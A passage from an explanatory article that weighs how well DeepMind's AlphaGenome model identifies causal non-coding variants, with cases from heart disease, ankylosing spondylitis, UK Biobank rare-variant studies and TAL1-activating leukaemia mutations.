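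Conservation is a less reliable guide for common diseases. A variant that raises the risk of a heart attack at 70 has little effect on how many children a person has, so selection against it may be weak. Moran suggests looking instead for stretches of DNA with few mutations across more than 500,000 sequenced human genomes. This would help with elements that arose recently. But even in a group that large, many letters that could change without harm will show no variants by chance, so researchers would have to pool neighbouring letters and lose detail.

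Avsec and colleagues proposed combining AlphaGenome with conservation scores, and DeepMind later did so in the AVI score, the Atlas's single number for ranking variants. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because conservation suggests that a position matters but not what it does.

Ignoring every variant in unconserved DNA would be a mistake, however, because a mutation can give an effect to DNA that had none. One of the *TAL1* leukaemia mutations inserts letters that create a new binding motif. When Avsec and colleagues ran in silico mutagenesis on the normal sequence, AlphaGenome predicted that no single-letter change within 40 letters of that position would affect *TAL1*. With the insertion present, it predicted that the new motif would raise the gene's activity, as experiments had already shown. Moran writes that a program should ignore variants affecting spurious sites in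 junk DNA, but a rule that ignored all variants in DNA that appears to do nothing could discard a mutation like this one.

### Testing DNA that never had a purpose

Researchers can measure how much activity arises by chance by putting DNA with no evolutionary history into a cell. If this DNA is as active as natural DNA, activity alone is poor evidence of function.

Random DNA is very often active in yeast. *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions* reports that 41 to 63 percent of random sequences 120 letters long worked as promoters. Almost all were weak, and only about 0.025 percent were significantly stronger than a typical yeast promoter. In *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024) found that yeast copied more than 99 percent of the letters in random DNA into RNA.

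Yeast has a compact genome crowded with genes, so it may be a poor guide to human cells. *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (Camellato, Brosh and colleagues, 2024) compared yeast with mouse embryonic stem cells. The researchers built a backwards copy of about 101,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1*. Reversing the sequence keeps its repeats and the proportions of its letters but destroys the gene and most of its control signals. In yeast, the reversed DNA was active along its whole length. In the mouse cells, it had no open chromatin and produced almost no RNA. It gave at most 4 RNA reads, compared with 10 to 30 for a typical gene-free stretch of mouse DNA of the same length.

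Reversing the sequence had also created many extra CG pairs, which can attract proteins that silence DNA. The team therefore built a version without CG pairs. The silencing marks disappeared, but the DNA remained inactive.

This result counts against the idea that mammalian cells routinely produce strong activity from meaningless DNA. But it came from one sequence in one cell type, and Camellato and colleagues say the sequence might have been too short to contain a suitable cluster of motifs by chance. Adult tissues may also activate such DNA more readily. In fruit flies, random sequences readily activate a gene in the middle and late stages of the embryo but rarely in the early ones, according to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. *Sequence determinants of human gene regulatory elements* also found random sequences that act as promoters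 or enhancers in laboratory tests. Natural junk DNA may be more active than reversed DNA because it includes the remains of mobile elements that once had their own promoters.

For human DNA, Luthra and colleagues used computer predictions instead of measurements. The predictions showed widespread chromatin activity in random sequences with the same mix of neighbouring letter pairs as human DNA. They showed very little in purely random sequences, according to *Explore features of DNA sequences in orchestrating cis-regulation*, a project page by one of the researchers.

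Such predictions can be wrong for this kind of DNA. *Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) tested Enformer, AlphaGenome's predecessor, on the reversed *HPRT1* sequence. Enformer predicted raised accessibility throughout, but the experiment had found none. The extra CG pairs may have caused this error, because they are common around promoters in natural DNA. Retraining Enformer on other engineered sequences reduced its errors, so the weakness may come partly from training only on natural genomes.

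AlphaGenome was also trained on natural genomes, although its final version was trained on mutated copies as well. *BEND 2.0* tested how well it could select artificial enhancers that would be active in some cell types and inactive in others. Its selections scored 0.707 higher than random ones on the benchmark's scale, almost the same as Enformer's gain of 0.700. AlphaGenome's average score was −0.222, while selecting by a repeat of the laboratory measurement gave +0.673. This task is harder than detecting whether DNA is active at all, so the result is only indirect evidence of how AlphaGenome would treat junk DNA.

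Luthra and colleagues did find that extremely high activity was rare in random DNA compared with natural DNA, both in yeast and in the human predictions, so it probably results from selection. A predicted change in a very active element therefore deserves more attention than the same relative change in a barely active one. AlphaGenome's ratio scores can be similar whether a variant halves a strong signal or a weak one, so a researcher has to check the predicted tracks to see how active the element was before the change.

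### Where junk DNA matters in the search for a variant

The junk DNA problem is most serious when a researcher scans a whole genome with no other evidence. Suppose AlphaGenome correctly identifies 1,000 variants that change chromatin accessibility, but only 10 percent of the affected elements matter to the body. Then 900 of the predictions are correct but medically irrelevant, and predicting accessibility more accurately would not reduce that number.

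In a GWAS, the association with the disease already shows that something in the block of DNA probably matters, so the amount of junk elsewhere in the genome makes little difference. Junk inside the block can still mislead researchers, because AlphaGenome may give a higher score to a variant that greatly changes an open site with no function than to a neighbouring variant that slightly changes a working enhancer.

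Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions with reporter experiments and found a correlation of 0.57, about the same as for the best competing models. This result addresses Salzberg's objection better than Moran's, because a sequence with no biological function can also activate a reporter gene. The CRISPR experiments are stronger evidence because they show whether a gene's activity depends on an element, although the body may tolerate a change in that activity.

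Avsec and colleagues also compared variants that probably affect human traits with matched controls. Very high AlphaGenome scores were more common among these variants than among the controls, which would be unlikely if the model mostly detected meaningless activity. But many of the variants that probably affect traits, especially those from GWAS, did not score that high.

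## Does it find the causal variants in heart disease, autoimmune disease and mental illness?

For common diseases, AlphaGenome would help most if it could take a credible set and identify the causal variant, its target gene and the direction of the effect. DeepMind tested some of these tasks on thousands of credible sets, and outside researchers have tried the model on individual diseases.

### Half of the credible sets, or a ninth

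Avsec and colleagues ran AlphaGenome on 18,537 credible sets from Open Targets to predict whether variants in each set make a plausible target gene more or less active. They counted only scores above a cutoff at which the model had predicted the direction of eQTL effects correctly 80 percent of the time. In 49 percent of the credible sets (about 9,100), at least one variant had a score above this cutoff. Under a stricter scoring method, only 11 percent (about 2,000) did.

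The 49 percent figure includes every credible set in which any variant passes the cutoff, so long lists pass more easily than short ones. In the osteoarthritis study described earlier, the average credible set held 23 variants. Suppose that each variant had a 3 percent chance of passing, whether or not it caused anything. The chance that at least one of the 23 would pass is:

1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 50 percent

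The 3 percent is hypothetical, but the example shows that a model could reach a figure like 49 percent without any ability to distinguish causal variants from non-causal ones.

The stricter method weights each variant's score by its fine-mapping probability. In the invented heart disease location from the first section, variant A had a 42 percent probability of being the cause and variant E had 5 percent. If the cutoff is 0.5, and AlphaGenome gives E a score of 1.2 and all the others zero, the location counts towards the 49 percent because E passes. After weighting, E's score is 0.06 and the location drops out. If A had the score of 1.2 instead, its weighted score would be 0.504, just enough to pass. The 11 percent are locations where fine-mapping and AlphaGenome both support the same variants, so a geneticist has more reason to act on them.

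Neither figure measures accuracy. The 80 percent comes from variants already known to be probable eQTLs, whereas the variant that passes in a credible set may not be causal. If its fine-mapping probability is 42 percent and the model gets the direction right 80 percent of the time, the chance that it is the cause and has the right direction is about 34 percent. The true chance may be higher, because a high score is some evidence that a variant has an effect, but we can't tell from this test how much higher.

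### Little overlap with eQTL studies

Avsec and colleagues compared these results with colocalisation, the standard way of matching a GWAS signal to an eQTL. They accepted a match only if the estimated probability of a shared causal variant was above 95 percent. The two methods assigned a direction of effect to largely different credible sets.

Avsec and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, and together they do cover more locations than either does alone. But the small overlap leaves few locations where one method can check the other. It also raises a doubt about the 80 percent, because the team set the cutoff using eQTLs and then applied it mostly to locations where colocalisation had found no convincing match. Variants there may differ from typical eQTLs, for instance by acting only in cells that nobody has sampled, or by acting from further away. Gayoso and colleagues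 describe a "systematic gap" between the variants found in such molecular studies and those found in GWAS, and attribute it partly to the limits of eQTL studies described earlier.

AlphaGenome's advantage was greatest for the rarer variants. Among the 20 percent of credible sets with the lowest variant frequencies, it gave a direction for about four times as many sets as colocalisation did. This makes sense because an eQTL study needs donors who carry the variant. Among 500 donors, about 255 carry at least one copy of a variant with a frequency of 30 percent, but only about 10 carry one with a frequency of 1 percent. AlphaGenome can make a prediction without carriers, but the prediction is then hard to check against donors' RNA.

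### Telling the cause from its neighbours

Predicting the direction of a variant's effect is useful only if the variant is causal. The earlier test mixed causal eQTLs with other variants, so its auROCs are a rough measure of how often a model would pick the causal one.

Suppose a credible set has five candidates, one of them causal, and the scores of causal and non-causal variants follow two bell curves of equal width. The causal variant would then come out on top this often:

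| Method | auROC | Causal variant ranked first of five |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 20% |
| AlphaGenome's own scores | 0.68 | 38% |
| Program trained on Borzoi's scores | 0.71 | 42% |
| Program trained on AlphaGenome's scores | 0.75 | 48% |

That would help researchers decide what to test first, but the top candidate would still be wrong about half the time. These variants were also eQTLs, chosen because they affect RNA, so variants that affect disease may be harder to recognise.

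Avsec and colleagues tested this more directly with 1,140 non-coding variants that probably affect complex traits, the kind studied in GWAS. They matched each with nine controls, 10,260 in all, and recorded which variants had an extreme AlphaGenome score on at least one track. Extreme scores were more common among the candidates than among the controls, and the difference grew as the team raised the cutoff for an extreme score. But the model also missed more candidates at higher cutoffs, and at strict ones it missed most of them. It did better on 338 variants that cause single-gene disorders.

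Strong enrichment can coexist with a poor yield, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 5 percent of the candidates and 0.5 percent of the controls pass a cutoff, a tenfold enrichment. The model would flag 57 candidates and 51 controls, and miss 1,083 candidates. Slightly more than half of the flagged variants would be candidates. In a credible set of 23 variants with one cause, a flagged variant would have about a 31 percent chance of being that cause, before accounting for its fine-mapping probability.

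The yield is low partly because most variants that GWAS detects are common and have small effects. Few common variants can have extreme quantile scores, because the scores rank common variants against one another. A causal variant that changes a gene's activity by 10 percent in one type of cell could easily fall in the middle of the distribution. Statistical fine-mapping selected the 1,140 candidates, so some may not be causal, and missing those would not be an error in the model.

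Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 can pinpoint causal variants at complex-trait locations.

### Heart disease: the cholesterol variant near *SORT1*

Experiments have identified the causal variant at one location linked to heart disease. People with a T instead of a G at a particular position on chromosome 1 tend to have less LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, and fewer heart attacks. In 2010, Kiran Musunuru and colleagues showed that the T creates a binding site for a transcription factor called C/EBP. Liver cells with the T make more RNA from *SORT1*, the gene for the protein sortilin. When the team raised the amount of sortilin in the livers of mice, the animals' LDL cholesterol fell.

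A complete prediction would therefore have to identify the variant, the new binding site, the rise in activity, the liver as the affected tissue and *SORT1* as the affected gene. Explaining the disease would also require knowing that more sortilin means less LDL cholesterol, which AlphaGenome does not predict.

Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Agent*, used this variant as a demonstration. They built an AI agent, a language model that can run AlphaGenome on request, and asked it to explain the variant's association with LDL cholesterol. The agent scored the variant, kept the results for relevant tissues, drew the predicted tracks and wrote a report. It chose *SORT1* as the most likely gene. DeepMind's team had used the same variant as an example and emphasised two neighbouring genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. Miao and colleagues then looked up all three genes in the GTEx liver data:

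| Gene | AlphaGenome quantile score | GTEx liver p-value |
|---|---|---|
| *SORT1* | 0.99982 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| *CELSR2* | 0.99998 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| *PSRC1* | 0.99998 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

All three scores are very high on the scale explained earlier. Only about 1 common variant in 11,000 has a larger predicted increase than this variant has for *SORT1*, and only about 1 in 100,000 for the other two genes. The model was right that the variant affects *SORT1*, and probably right about the other genes, since GTEx donors with the variant also have different amounts of RNA from those genes. This is good evidence that AlphaGenome can recognise a variant with strong effects on gene activity.

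It is much weaker evidence that AlphaGenome can find the gene behind a disease. *SORT1* has the lowest of the three scores, so a researcher who picked the highest-scoring gene would have chosen the wrong one. The model's weakness at long range may have contributed, because the calibration preprint found that its predictions for this distant *SORT1* enhancer were far too small.

The agent preferred *SORT1* partly for its high score and partly because its protein, sortilin, has a known role in releasing cholesterol-carrying particles from the liver. Only the second reason distinguishes *SORT1* from the neighbouring genes, and biologists discovered that role by experiment. The agent also answered all 30 of the team's benchmark queries correctly, but these tested whether it ran AlphaGenome properly, not whether the predictions were true.

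Miao and colleagues present the disagreement with DeepMind's team as a strength of their system, because users can re-examine a published conclusion with one request. They also acknowledge that it is hard to identify the causal gene when a variant is an eQTL for several neighbouring genes. Even perfect RNA prediction would not remove that difficulty. If a variant changes the expression of three genes, researchers would still have to find out which of them affects cholesterol.

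The example also begins with the variant already chosen. A harder test would start with a genomic region linked to coronary heart disease whose causal variant and gene are unknown, use AlphaGenome to pick them, and then check those picks in liver, heart or artery cells. Nobody appears to have published a successful test of this kind.

### Autoimmune disease: five variants in ankylosing spondylitis

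In autoimmune disease, one study used new genetic data on ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine in which vertebrae can fuse together. The best-known risk factor is a version of an immune gene called *HLA-B\*27*, but it accounts for only part of the inherited risk. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 7,551 patients and about 1.26 million other people in three large health databases, and found 30 locations in the genome associated with the disease.

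They then applied four fine-mapping methods and kept 64 variants that had a probability above 50 percent in at least three methods. They selected five of these for AlphaGenome. The table names each variant by the gene the team assigned to its location.

| Variant | Gene | Methods in agreement | AlphaGenome's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs79032618 | *ACTB* | 3 of 4 | Extreme in six categories of measurement |
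| rs139600027 | *NKAPL* | 4 of 4 | Extreme in four categories; more open chromatin in monocytes |
| rs4672503 | *B3GNT2* | 4 of 4 | Strongest in B cells |
| rs1343151 | *IL23R* | 4 of 4 | Fewer extreme scores |
| rs26509 | *ERAP1* | 3 of 4 | Fewer extreme scores |

"Extreme" here means a quantile score beyond ±0.99. The variant at *ACTB* reached this level for two measures of chromatin accessibility, one histone mark, two measures of RNA and the sites where transcription starts. The model predicted altered splicing and less RNA at *ACTB* in the spleen. Meng and colleagues recommend studying the variant in the laboratory and say that the scores do not prove it causes the disease.

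That caution is justified, because the size of the model's scores did not match the strength of the other evidence about the genes. *IL23R* and *ERAP1* are among the best-established genes for ankylosing spondylitis, yet their variants had the least striking predictions. The model may have missed real effects in these genes, or fine-mapping may have picked the wrong variants.

The predicted RNA changes at *ACTB* appeared in almost every tissue. Meng and colleagues take the effects in T cells, B cells, spleen and gut as evidence that the variant is relevant to the disease. This evidence is weak, because a variant with predicted effects almost everywhere will also have them in immune tissues. Their chromatin predictions differed more between tissues, so they may be more informative.

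Fine-mapping had already picked these variants from their credible sets before the team scored them with AlphaGenome. To test whether the model could find the cause, the team would have had to score the other candidates at each location too, and check whether the favoured variant stood out. An extreme score alone is not enough, because each variant is scored on many tracks and could get an extreme score on one of them by chance. A variant with a 1 percent chance of an extreme score on each of 100 unrelated tracks would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. AlphaGenome has thousands of tracks, although many of them are closely related.

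The fine-mapping also has problems. Two of the four methods produced identical lists of likely variants, so agreement among three methods can amount to agreement between two. For 48 of the 64 variants, the size of the effect differed among the three databases by more than chance would easily explain. When the team left out FinnGen, the Finnish database, only 13 of 36 associated regions remained significant. If fine-mapping has picked out a variant that doesn't cause the disease, a confident AlphaGenome prediction could make the mistake more convincing.

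Meng and colleagues did carry out laboratory experiments, but on different genes. They had used eQTL data to identify seven genes whose signals matched the disease signals, and none of the seven is in the table. They reduced the activity of two of them, *TBKBP1* and *XCL1*, in a line of leukaemic T cells. With less *TBKBP1*, the cells made 76 percent less RNA for the inflammatory protein IL-6. With less *XCL1*, they made 82 percent less RNA for CCL5, a protein that attracts immune cells. A third gene, *TIMD4*, had no clear effect on the immune genes they measured.

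These results support roles for *TBKBP1* and *XCL1* in immune cells, but they do not test any of AlphaGenome's five predictions. To test one, a laboratory could put both versions of rs79032618 into immune cells and compare the RNA, as Stankey's team did for the variant near *ETS2*. Editing the single letter in its natural place in the genome would be better, because it would also show whether *ACTB* is the gene it affects.

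### Mental illness: little to go on

The evidence is thinnest for mental illness. No published study appears to have used AlphaGenome to find a causal variant for schizophrenia or depression and then confirmed it in the laboratory.

The closest result comes from Miao and colleagues, who report that an AI "co-scientist" built with their system identified a new splicing variant associated with the risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). AlphaGenome is good at predicting splicing changes, and these predictions are easy to test because a laboratory can look for the altered RNA. But an association does not show that the variant causes ADHD. Even if cells do splice the RNA differently, researchers would have to show that this variant, rather than a nearby variant inherited with it, accounts for the risk, and that the altered RNA has an effect in the brain.

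Avsec and colleagues show AlphaGenome's predictions for several variants that disrupt splicing in people with autism. The SpliceAI paper had already reported these variants, with experimental confirmation, in 2019, so AlphaGenome's success with them shows that it can reproduce known splicing effects. A disrupted gene in a person with autism may also not be the cause of the autism.

DeepMind's team also tested the model on variants that alter chromatin accessibility in microglia, the brain's immune cells, and it outperformed Borzoi and ChromBPNet. This result gives some reason to think that AlphaGenome's chromatin predictions work in brain cells. But microglia are only one of the brain's many cell types, and the test did not measure behaviour or diagnosis, so it is still unclear whether the predictions can explain a GWAS signal for a mental illness.

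Evidence is scarce for mental illnesses because they are hard to study by any of these methods, so the scarcity is not a sign that the model fails here. Researchers can take blood from living volunteers but seldom brain tissue, and some risk variants probably act during development, long before anyone becomes ill. These obstacles would make a model that predicts effects from sequence especially useful, but they also make its predictions especially hard to check.

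### Rare variants in UK Biobank

Rare variants can have larger effects than the common variants that most GWAS find. Gareth Hawkes, the Exeter geneticist who worked with DeepMind on the Atlas, used its predictions to look for rare non-coding variants that affect measurable physical traits.

The data come from UK Biobank, which has sequenced its participants' whole genomes (*Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, 2025). Hawkes's protein analysis used data from over 54,000 of them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), he grouped rare variants by their predicted molecular effects and found 22 percent more non-coding associations than he could have detected otherwise. They included variants that affect blood levels of the proteins PLA2G7, which researchers have linked to ageing, and EGLN1, which helps cells sense oxygen.

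Grouping is necessary because a rare variant has too few carriers to test alone. If five people carry it, their average protein level could differ from everyone else's by chance. Researchers therefore combine many rare variants from one stretch of DNA and compare everyone who carries any of them with everyone who carries none. In a simple version of this comparison, called a burden test, the strength of the evidence is roughly:

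*z* = *f* × *β* × √*N*

*N* is the number of carriers, *f* is the share of carriers whose variant has an effect, and *β* is the size of that effect in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ. A larger *z* means stronger evidence. The formula assumes that each person carries at most one of the variants and that carriers are a small minority.

Suppose a stretch of non-coding DNA has 100 rare variants with five carriers each. Ten of them raise a protein's level by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other 90 have no effect.

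| Variants tested | Carriers | Share with a real effect | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that has an effect | 5 | 100% | 3.4 |
| All 100 together | 500 | 10% | 3.4 |
| A filtered group: 8 with an effect, 8 without | 80 | 50% | 6.7 |
| Only the 10 with an effect | 50 | 100% | 10.6 |

Testing all 100 variants together is no better than testing one, because the harmless variants weaken the signal as much as the extra carriers strengthen it. An imperfect filter doubles *z*, even though it discards two of the ten variants that matter and lets through eight harmless ones. This is what Hawkes means when he compares the method to making a haystack smaller, as reported by NIHR Exeter BRC.

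The difference between 3.4 and 6.7 matters because these studies run so many tests. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (2025), an earlier study by Hawkes and colleagues, ran 123 million group tests on non-coding variants and the levels of 2,907 proteins. A simple correction for that many tests requires a *z* of about 6.25. A filter that left only a hundredth as many groups to test would also help, by lowering the requirement to about 5.5, but removing the harmless variants helps more.

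Non-coding variants are also hard to group because their effects go in different directions. Most rare variants that damage a protein-coding gene lower the protein's level, but in the earlier study, rare non-coding variants were almost as likely to raise a protein's level as to lower it. If four of the eight useful variants in the filtered group raised the level and four lowered it by the same amount, *z* would be zero on average. Variance-component tests avoid this cancellation by looking for unusually large differences in either direction, though they are less powerful when all the effects go the same way. Predicted directions could solve the problem by separating the variants that should raise a gene's activity from those that should lower it. Direction is also AlphaGenome's strongest prediction, at least for variants fairly near the gene.

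Researchers can also give each variant a weight instead of using a strict cutoff. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* describes a method that combines several kinds of information about each variant and estimates how much each kind matters for a particular gene and trait. In UK Biobank, the method found 10.2 percent more associations with blood traits. This gain cannot be compared with Hawkes's because the studies looked at different traits and variants, but both suggest that better information about rare variants generally leads to more discoveries. Another model's predictions might therefore have produced part of Hawkes's gain.

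Even so, the protein result is some of the best evidence that AlphaGenome helps with human genetics outside DeepMind's own benchmarks. The model was not trained on protein levels, and meaningless predictions should not produce a 22 percent gain in a properly controlled analysis. Google DeepMind does not report how many associations the 22 percent represents, or whether they reappeared in a second group of people. Protein levels also depend much more directly on gene activity than diseases do, so they are an easier test.

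Hawkes then studied body mass index, which depends on appetite, metabolism and behaviour, among other things. From hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank, he kept the 1 percent that the Atlas predicts to have the greatest impact, and found 19 regions associated with body mass index. If he ranked the variants by the Atlas's AVI score, the result is partly due to evolutionary conservation, which the score includes.

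Finding a region this way does not identify which of its variants are causal. The test shows that carriers of the selected variants differ on average from other people, but half of those variants could be harmless, as in the table. Researchers also have to rule out that the difference comes from a nearby common or protein-coding variant that many of the carriers happen to share. They would then need to test the variants individually in cells that influence body weight, perhaps from fat or the brain, and find out which genes respond.

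## Does it explain the mutations that drive cancers?

Researchers can find most of a tumour's own mutations by comparing its DNA with the patient's healthy tissue, so they don't have to untangle a block of inherited variants as they would in a GWAS. But they have many mutations to sort through. Jenkac, Herlihy and colleagues (2026), in *Computational and experimental strategies for functional validation of non-coding variants*, cite an analysis of 506 pancreatic tumours that found an average of 2.22 mutations per million letters, 98.95 percent of them non-coding. In a genome of 3 billion letters, that comes to about 6,700 mutations per tumour, with only about 70 in coding DNA. A few of the mutations are drivers, which help the cancer cells grow or survive, and the rest are passengers.

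DeepMind's main evidence that AlphaGenome can help with this problem is a set of leukaemia mutations near the gene *TAL1*.

### How mutations switch on *TAL1*

*TAL1* encodes a transcription factor that early blood-forming cells need. The gene normally shuts down as T cells develop, but it is abnormally active in many patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (T-ALL), an aggressive blood cancer. Sometimes a rearranged chromosome causes this. But *The role of noncoding mutations in blood cancers* (Rahman and Mansour, 2019) describes a group of patients who had no visible damage near the gene, even though many of them used only one of their two copies of *TAL1*. That pattern suggested a hidden change on the same chromosome as the active copy.

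In 2014, Marc Mansour and colleagues found one. They began with Jurkat cells, a laboratory line from a T-ALL patient. A histone mark of active DNA, H3K27ac, covered a long stretch around *TAL1* in these cells but not in normal blood stem cells. The team found 12 extra letters within that stretch, about 7,500 letters before the start of the gene. Eight of 146 children with T-ALL had small changes at the same place, each 2 to 18 letters long. Remission samples from two of these children lacked the mutation, so their tumours had acquired it.

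All the mutations created a binding motif for MYB, a transcription factor important in T-ALL cells. MYB attracts a protein that adds H3K27ac marks, and several other transcription factors, including TAL1 itself, then bind beside MYB. The mutation therefore creates a new enhancer. To confirm this, the team deleted about 180 letters around the insertion in Jurkat cells, and the cells stopped expressing *TAL1*. Deleting the same stretch from the unmutated chromosome had no effect.

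Another group independently discovered the same site. *Site- and allele-specific polycomb dysregulation in T-cell leukaemia* (2015) reports that the mutated copy loses a repressive mark, H3K27me3, and gains H3K27ac. Identifying these patients matters because they tend to do badly, according to *Harnessing the MYB-dependent TAL1 5’super-enhancer for targeted therapy in T-ALL*.

Researchers later found two more groups of non-coding mutations that activate *TAL1*. One is a single-letter change in an intron. The other is an insertion past the end of the gene, which also creates a MYB motif and an enhancer.

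### What AlphaGenome predicted

Avsec and colleagues ran AlphaGenome on mutations from all three groups and looked most closely at one from the upstream site, in which the letters ACG replace a single C. The model predicted more H3K27ac at the mutation, along with more H3K4me1, another mark typical of enhancers. It predicted less of two repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and more of a mark that accompanies copying into RNA across the gene. It also predicted more *TAL1* RNA.

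These predictions fit the laboratory findings and make sense as steps in one process. However, the model derives all its tracks from one shared description of the DNA, so the predictions do not independently confirm each other.

AlphaGenome has no track for the exact cell in which T-ALL begins, so the team used the nearest available match, common myeloid progenitors that carry the surface protein CD34. These early blood-forming cells normally develop into red cells, platelets and several kinds of white cell, but not into T cells. *TAL1* is probably already active in them, so the prediction shows the mutation increasing the gene's activity, which is slightly different from reactivating a gene that T cells have shut down. There was also no contact map for these cells, so the team averaged the folding scores across other tissues.

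The result does not seem to depend much on this choice. When Avsec and colleagues repeated the analysis on every RNA track, the real mutations stood out most from the controls in the thymus, where T cells mature, and in early blood cells. This agrees with the 2014 experiments, in which the mutated enhancer worked in leukaemic T cells but not in a kidney cell line.

The controls were insertions of the same length at the same position, with the letters shuffled. For the single-letter change, the team used the other possible letters at that site. The real mutations raised predicted *TAL1* activity more than the controls did and produced a different pattern across the other tracks, so the model was responding to the particular letters, not just to the presence of extra DNA. But because every control was at a site where mutations were already known to cause leukaemia, the comparison doesn't test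 whether AlphaGenome would have picked out that site from the rest of the genome.

In silico mutagenesis linked the new MYB motif to the predicted increases in *TAL1* RNA, chromatin accessibility and H3K27ac. The analysis also identified a second motif nearby that resembles the binding motifs of ETS transcription factors. This second motif affected the predictions only in the mutated sequence.

Nobody knows what the ETS-like motif does. A protein that binds it could plausibly work with MYB, because the 2014 team noticed likely binding sites for ETS1, GATA3 and RUNX1 around the mutation. A laboratory could alter the motif in Jurkat cells and see whether *TAL1* activity falls. If activity fell, AlphaGenome would have contributed something new about this enhancer.

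Costa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription factor cooperativity at a GATA3 tandem DNA sequence*, used CRISPR to screen for the proteins that keep *TAL1* overactive and identified GATA3 as the key one. They also found that the mutant enhancer needs a tandem GATA3 site. Avsec and colleagues describe the MYB and ETS-like motifs but no GATA3 motif, so their account of the enhancer may be incomplete.

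### What a known answer can prove

AlphaGenome could not have memorised the effect of these mutations, because it learned from the reference genome, which has no insertion at this site. It must have learned from other sites what a MYB motif does in blood cells and applied that here. This is good evidence that the model has learned something general about gene control.

This example is weaker evidence that the model can find driver mutations. Avsec and colleagues knew the gene, the location and the direction of the effect before they began. They also chose which example to publish, and they were unlikely to choose one where the model failed.

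The mutations are also a favourable test for AlphaGenome. They create a complete motif in DNA that previously had no effect on *TAL1*, which gives the model a large change to detect. The motif is common in active blood-cell enhancers, and its partner sites were already in place. The upstream site is also close to the gene, which helps because AlphaGenome's accuracy falls with distance.

Many cancer mutations are harder for AlphaGenome to interpret because they act over longer distances or have subtler effects. Rahman and Mansour describe an enhancer of the cancer gene *MYC* that lies 1.47 million letters from the gene and is present in extra copies in about 5 percent of T-ALL tumours. AlphaGenome's window of about 1 million letters is too short to include both the enhancer and the gene. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, some mutations damage an enhancer of the protective gene *PAX5*. When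 researchers deleted that enhancer in a line of B cells, *PAX5* activity fell by only 40 percent, a much subtler change than switching on a silent gene.

*Reactivation of a TAL1 progenitor cell enhancer region by non-coding somatic variants*, a preprint from May 2026, provides a counter-example even at *TAL1*. It describes a fourth group of mutations, found in 6 percent of T-ALLs that express the gene. Some create a MYB motif, and others duplicate a stretch of DNA that already contains one. They revive an enhancer that blood stem cells normally use, and the cells then make a short form of *TAL1* RNA that begins partway through the gene. The researchers report that AlphaGenome predicted neither the enhancer's activity nor the short RNA.

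| Mutations | Approximate distance from the gene's usual start | AlphaGenome's result |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream insertions | 7,500 letters | Raised *TAL1* more than controls |
| Single-letter change | Within an intron | Raised *TAL1* more than controls |
| Insertion past the gene's far end | 20,000 letters | Raised *TAL1* more than controls |
| Insertions and duplications further downstream | 29,000 letters | Missed |

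Distance alone probably does not explain the failure, since the third group is not much closer than the fourth. The RNA's unusual starting point may have made the case harder, or the model may not detect an enhancer that is active in only a few cells. Anyone relying on AlphaGenome to search for *TAL1* mutations would have missed this group. Mansour told The New York Times that scientists "still need to go to the lab."

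### Finding a driver among thousands of mutations

A more demanding test would give AlphaGenome every mutation in a tumour without saying which gene is involved. Suppose a pancreatic tumour has about 6,600 non-coding mutations and one of them is a driver. If the researchers keep only mutations with scores as extreme as those of the top 1 percent of common variants, and passengers pass at that rate, about 66 passengers will remain. Even if the driver passes, it will be one of about 67 candidates. Using many tracks would let more passengers through, while looking only at known cancer genes would remove most of them.

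To make the test fair, the researchers would have to choose the tracks, cutoffs and scoring method in advance. They would need DNA from each patient's tumour and healthy tissue, to exclude inherited variants, and RNA from the same tumour. If AlphaGenome predicted that a mutation activates a gene, more of that gene's RNA should come from the chromosome with the mutation than from the other copy. The researchers would then test the strongest candidates in the laboratory, using CRISPR to remove the mutation from cancer cells or add it to cells without it. Rahman and Mansour recommend much the same sequence of checks for any suspected non-coding driver.

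*The genomic basis of childhood T-lineage acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes a suitable dataset of tumour and remission samples from more than 1,300 children, with both genome and RNA sequencing. It would include tumours with known *TAL1* mutations. The researchers could hide these tumours among the others and count how many of the mutations AlphaGenome misses.

The model would also have to beat simpler methods. A program that looked for new MYB motifs near known leukaemia genes could find two of the three *TAL1* groups that DeepMind tested. A method called cis-X found the intronic mutation. As *Revana* explains, cis-X uses tumour RNA to find genes that are unusually active or active mainly from one copy, then looks for mutations that might be responsible. It therefore starts with evidence that a gene's activity is abnormal, which AlphaGenome lacks because it uses only the DNA. Combining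 the two might work better than either alone.

Finding the same place mutated in many tumours is a useful clue, but it can mislead. *Genome wide analysis of somatic noncoding mutation patterns*, which covers 3,949 tumours of 19 types, found clusters of probable passengers near tissue-specific genes, such as *ALB* in the liver. A mutation there could change *ALB* activity, and AlphaGenome could predict the change correctly, even if the mutation had nothing to do with the cancer. The study's more likely drivers were in promoters and enhancers, often near genes with known links to cancer.

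### From 3,614 mutations to one enhancer

Even a careful statistical search can require a lot of laboratory work afterwards. In pancreatic cancer research that Jenkac and colleagues review, Zhong and colleagues analysed 506 tumours to find regulatory elements with more mutations than expected, then tested many of the mutations in reporter assays.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Elements with more mutations than expected | 314 |
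| Mutations in those elements | 3,614 |
| Mutations tested (calculated from the reported percentage) | About 915 |
| Mutations that changed reporter activity | 178, or 19 percent of those tested |
| Elements traced to a gene by further experiments | 1 |

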